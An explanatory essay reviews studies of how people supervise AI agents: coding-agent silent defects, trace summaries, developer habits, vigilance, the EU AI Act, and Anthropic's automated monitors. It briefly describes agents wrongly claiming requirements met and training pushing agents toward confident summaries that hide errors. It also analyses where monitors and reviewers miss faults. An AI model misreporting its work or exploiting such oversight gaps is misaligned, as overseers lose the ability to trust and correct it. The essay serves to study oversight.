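| Predicting, if it makes people more perceptive | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Predicting, if it makes people more suspicious | 60% | 22% | 1.0 |

Predicting raises recall by the same amount in both cases, but in the last row people have only become readier to complain.

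The trial would need to be much larger than most experiments with agents so far. If making predictions improved fault-finding by a third of a standard deviation, about the size of the gap in the robot experiment, researchers would need around 150 people in each of the four groups, or 600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing every participant both a faulty and a sound agent, in random order, would roughly halve the number of people needed, although participants might then find the fault by comparing the two agents.

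The faulty agent should have some faults that occur once and others that recur. If surprise helps people remember faults, predicting should mainly improve recall of those that occur once, because people will come to expect the recurring ones. At the end, everyone should also predict the agent's moves on new recordings, so that the researchers can see whether practice at predicting improves prediction, fault-finding or both.

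## Monitoring agents that do real work

Companies now use AI agents to write software, search the web and fill in forms, and they expect people to catch the agents' mistakes. Recent studies of this work measure how well people find faults, not how well they predict the agent's next action. In the most detailed study, programmers corrected only 39% of the defects missed by automatic checks, and they were usually confident about the code they got wrong.

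### What changes outside a game

Most of these agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge number of examples to produce text. They can type any command or write any file, so nobody can list their possible actions the way Koujalgi's team listed the squares on a board. A coding agent could write the same correct function in thousands of ways, so a supervisor who expected a different version has not misunderstood anything important. Useful predictions are coarser, such as whether the agent will finish the job or whether it will touch the customer database. These predictions can still be hard to make. People were right only 58% of the time about whether the AI pilot would land.

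Faults are also rarer in real work than in most of the experiments. People reviewing the Tug-of-War agent had ten bugs to find in two decisions. Someone who supervises a good agent may see hundreds of sound results between errors. When errors are that rare, even a careful observer's alarms are mostly false, as the first section showed.

False alarms had no consequences for the volunteers in those experiments, but on the job each one interrupts useful work. Suppose a supervisor wrongly halts an agent at 1% of its sound actions and needs five minutes to sort out each halt. If the agent takes 2,000 sound actions a day, the supervisor would raise 20 false alarms and spend 100 minutes sorting them out. With twenty such agents, false alarms would take up about 33 hours a day, more than one person could handle.

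The volunteers also gave one agent their full attention, usually for two hours or less. Supervisors may have other work to do, and many want an agent to free up time for that work.

Supervisors of real work have some advantages over people watching a recorded game. A person who set the task usually knows what a good result looks like, and can often test the finished work before anyone depends on it. Someone watching a recorded game has neither advantage, so the percentages from the game experiments are weak evidence of how many errors a supervisor will catch. The mistakes people made in those experiments are a better guide to what can go wrong. One mistake was trusting an agent because it won, even though it had a hidden defect.

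### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this problem in programming. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, who said they checked less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry, or once the AI had done well for a while. Some did this deliberately, but others realised only afterwards. One recalled that a reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". People could also stay busy without evaluating anything, for instance by replying "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

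The researchers then observed 36 people who knew at least basic Python as they used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent edited the program directly. Participants could submit a solution only after it passed a hidden set of tests, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but still passed the tests. In the last two, it failed the tests and a comment explained the problem. Participants readily identified these visible failures, as expected, since the comment pointed to the error and they could not move on until the code passed.

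Participants corrected the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). The rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate depends as much on which defects the researchers chose as on the participants' ability.

The task with the 75% rate involved adding up a customer's charges. The defective program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would reveal the fault, because the program would report a balance of 50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

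Dissanayake's team traced how far participants got towards a correction like this:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant said that after the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct".

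Telling people to check more would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, because nearly all of them already checked. They needed to choose a test that would give a different result if the program were wrong. Even then, in five tasks people produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Correction rates showed no such relationship with experience of AI agents. In the lander experiment, by contrast, better players were hardly any better at predicting the AI pilot. The difference makes sense if finding a fault depends more on knowing the work than on knowing the agent.

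### Confidence, time and gaze

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the silent defect in place, they answered 4 or 5. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had corrected the defect and 4.12 when they had not. They were then shown how their solutions had done. In the second round the averages were 4.22 and 3.94, so the feedback did little to make confidence a better indicator of whether they had corrected the defect.

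People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people corrected one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they corrected. But they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a bug may itself make a person feel thorough.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, 62% compared with 43%. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. That is plausible, but correcting a defect also takes time, and participants may have spent some of the pauses waiting for the agent. Requiring people to spend longer on each task therefore might not lead them to correct more defects.

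Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. People who corrected a defect moved their eyes less than people who missed one, with 147 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per minute compared with 167. But the 16 people with one success and one miss made about seven more fixations per minute in the task they got right, so the first result may have reflected differences between people. Heart rate and breathing, measured by a watch, did not reliably distinguish successes from misses either. A company could not yet use these signals to tell whether a supervisor is checking the work.

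The main results also omit how often people wrongly suspected the correct programs. Participants corrected 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They may have become better at testing, or just more suspicious. The share who did some extra checking stayed at about 92%, which suggests that their tests improved, but a count of false alarms would have shown which explanation was right.

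### Reading a record of the agent's steps

Many agents produce a trace, a record of their plans, actions and reasons, so that people can check how they reached a result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how useful traces are, using Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that works in a web browser. Its trace combines the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

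In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and got a wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the browser showed only two.

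Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand for the second study: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions behind the answer. When the agent's answer was wrong, people identified it as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different questions, so some of the gap may be due to how hard the questions were.

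People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but can leave out an error within one of them. For example, "find the price, multiply by four, compare" looks sound even if the agent found the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full trace and compared this new interface with the original. Participants judged four answers with each, two right and two wrong. The paper reports average accuracy of 73% with the original and 77% with the new interface. Its other averages make it possible to work out the counts behind those figures:

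| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found the same number of errors with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because they raised two fewer false alarms. They found errors about 15% faster with it, but the study had so few people that this difference could be due to chance. With the new interface, people were at least as confident when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one, where their confidence averaged 4.7.

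Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so they also appeared beside requirements it wrongly claimed to have met. The Tug-of-War display let people check the agent's forecasts against the rules of the game, but these ticks mostly repeated claims that people still needed to check.

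### How developers supervise coding agents

People in experiments know that somebody is studying how they check an agent's work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 software developers described how they supervise agents in their own jobs. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and did most of their supervising before it started or after it finished.

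Before a task, developers wrote standing instructions and set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also went over the agent's plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. A developer who forbids deletions has foreseen a kind of failure, but doesn't need to predict the agent's next action or know when the failure would happen. Some developers had learned what their agent tended to get wrong and used that to decide how much detail to give it.

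They did most of their checking afterwards, using several shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. When an agent used a programming library they didn't know, some simply trusted it. Relying on passing tests would miss the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

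These shortcuts are often sensible, because an agent can write more code than a person has time to read. One developer read and approved every line for serious work, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Correcting an agent could add to the reading, because the agent might also change other parts of the program, and the developer then had to review everything again.

Interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers seldom watched their agents partly because the tasks were small and quick. The longest runs have since become longer. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before a person stepped in, but the length that only one run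 in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

### Attention over long sessions

Watching for something that rarely happens is difficult even when the signal is simple. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a plain dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Mackworth's task is a fairly good model of watching a screen and waiting for an agent to do something wrong, but a poor model of reading code, which takes thought.

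A supervisor who notices a problem may not be ready to take over. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task and a computer adviser that eventually failed. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after it failed. Leaving decisions to the adviser had weakened people's understanding, though less so when they kept more control.

The coding experiment is a more recent test of how quickly people relax. Participants corrected a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct program in between. A single success may have been enough to make them less careful again.

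However, this result is fragile because the second group had only six people and the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. It reports a 40% success rate for all silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35 tasks, but the two groups had only 13 successes in total. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its score is 2 of 11, and the difference between the groups is no longer significant in a simple test (*p* ≈ 0.14). Dissanayake's team themselves call the evidence suggestive.

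The experiment also did not test long monitoring. Participants did better in the second half of the session than in the first, and they had a program to finish, which is more engaging than waiting for an alarm. A more direct test would have people supervise a mostly reliable agent for several hours, with a few faults placed early for some people and late for others.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

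Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", an effect that goes beyond short-term fatigue. A supervisor needs to know the work well, follow what the agent is doing and question its results. But someone who delegates the work gets less practice at it, and someone who approves repeated requests may stop reading them. As the agent improves, it needs help less often, and the supervisor is less prepared to give it.

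They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies can use people's approvals to train agents. If tired supervisors tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may lead the agent to produce more of them, which would make its errors harder to notice. This could happen even if the agent had no intention to deceive.

Probably the best objection to this argument is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. The coding experiment gives this some support. After one round of feedback, participants corrected nearly twice as many silent defects, and those who regularly gave agents long tasks were no worse at finding defects than those who seldom did. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but if using agents quickly ruined people's judgement, the results might have shown some sign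 of it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine user evaluates a page, whereas an agent's supervisor must follow a plan with many steps as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people's habits to catch up. The first point is persuasive for long tasks, but less so for the small ones that developers delegated in Dhanorkar's study. The second depends on how agents change, since a new version may make fewer errors as well as different ones.

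There is still little direct evidence that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Mitchell's team cites users' own reports, research on older kinds of automation, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these measures whether a person catches fewer of an agent's errors after months of supervising it. The team also draws on the interviews with the 17 developers, and Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

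One of their proposals, planting known errors in an agent's work and recording how many its supervisors catch, could provide the missing evidence. If a supervisor caught 16 of 20 errors in January and 9 of 20 equally hard to spot in June, that would be a reason to worry. Planting errors also makes faults more common, which might help people stay alert. But supervisors may learn to recognise the planted errors, and someone must make sure that none reaches a customer.

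### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and to stop it.

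These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring and credit. For high-risk AI inside other regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says the delay is meant to give authorities time to finish technical standards and guidelines.

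Measured against these demands, people's performance so far is mixed at best:

| What an overseer must be able to do | Evidence from the recent studies |
|---|---|
| Notice abnormal behaviour | Programmers corrected 28 of 71 silent defects |
| Interpret the output | In 5 of 35 tasks, they saw evidence of a defect and did not recognise it |
| Stay aware of over-reliance | They were confident in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a defect |
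| Intervene | Some developers found it more reliable to stop an agent and start again than to redirect it |

Most of these people were using coding agents, which the Act does not automatically classify as high-risk. A trained loan officer using a narrower system might do much better. Article 14 requires companies to make oversight possible, but it sets no minimum detection rate and does not require them to guarantee that a person will catch every error. It also does not require an overseer to predict the system's next action, although understanding a system's limits does mean knowing roughly where it is likely to fail.

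The comparison shows that companies will need to test oversight as well as provide for it. A stop button and a full record of the agent's actions are of little use if the overseer sees no reason to stop the agent. A provider could run a test like the one above with real overseers and report the share of faults they caught and how often they raised false alarms, though the forthcoming standards may require less.

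### Thirty thousand agents at once

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic uses most, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Even if one person could follow ten at once, the company would need 3,000 people on every shift to watch them all. It mainly uses other software to monitor them.

An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* reports that the monitor screened more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A person who checked one decision a second for eight hours would get through 28,800 and, on average, see fewer than one that the monitor would have blocked. Hardly anyone could stay alert for something so rare, which is a good reason to leave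 this first check to software.

A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. With so few cases, reviewers can spend time on each one and design a proper test, as the more successful programmers did. Finished code also needs review, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

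Reviewers can recognise only the faults that the software passes on to them. If the software passes on 60% of serious faults and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the whole system finds 48%. Even perfect reviewers could not raise that above 60%. Anthropic publishes counts of blocked actions and escalated cases, but these are not enough to calculate the share of serious faults that its software passes on, because they leave out the faults the software missed.

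The programs that chose highlights from game recordings could also leave out the moments that mattered most. A separate monitor doesn't rely on the agent's own estimates, as those programs did, but it has blind spots too, and it may share some with the agent if it runs on a similar language model.

A random sample would help find these blind spots, but it would have to be large. If people read 50 transcripts chosen at random and find nothing wrong, the true share of faulty ones could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, they would need to read about 3,000 without finding a fault. Both figures assume that readers recognise every fault they see. If they recognised only 39%, as the programmers did with silent defects, the 3,000 would rise to about 7,700.
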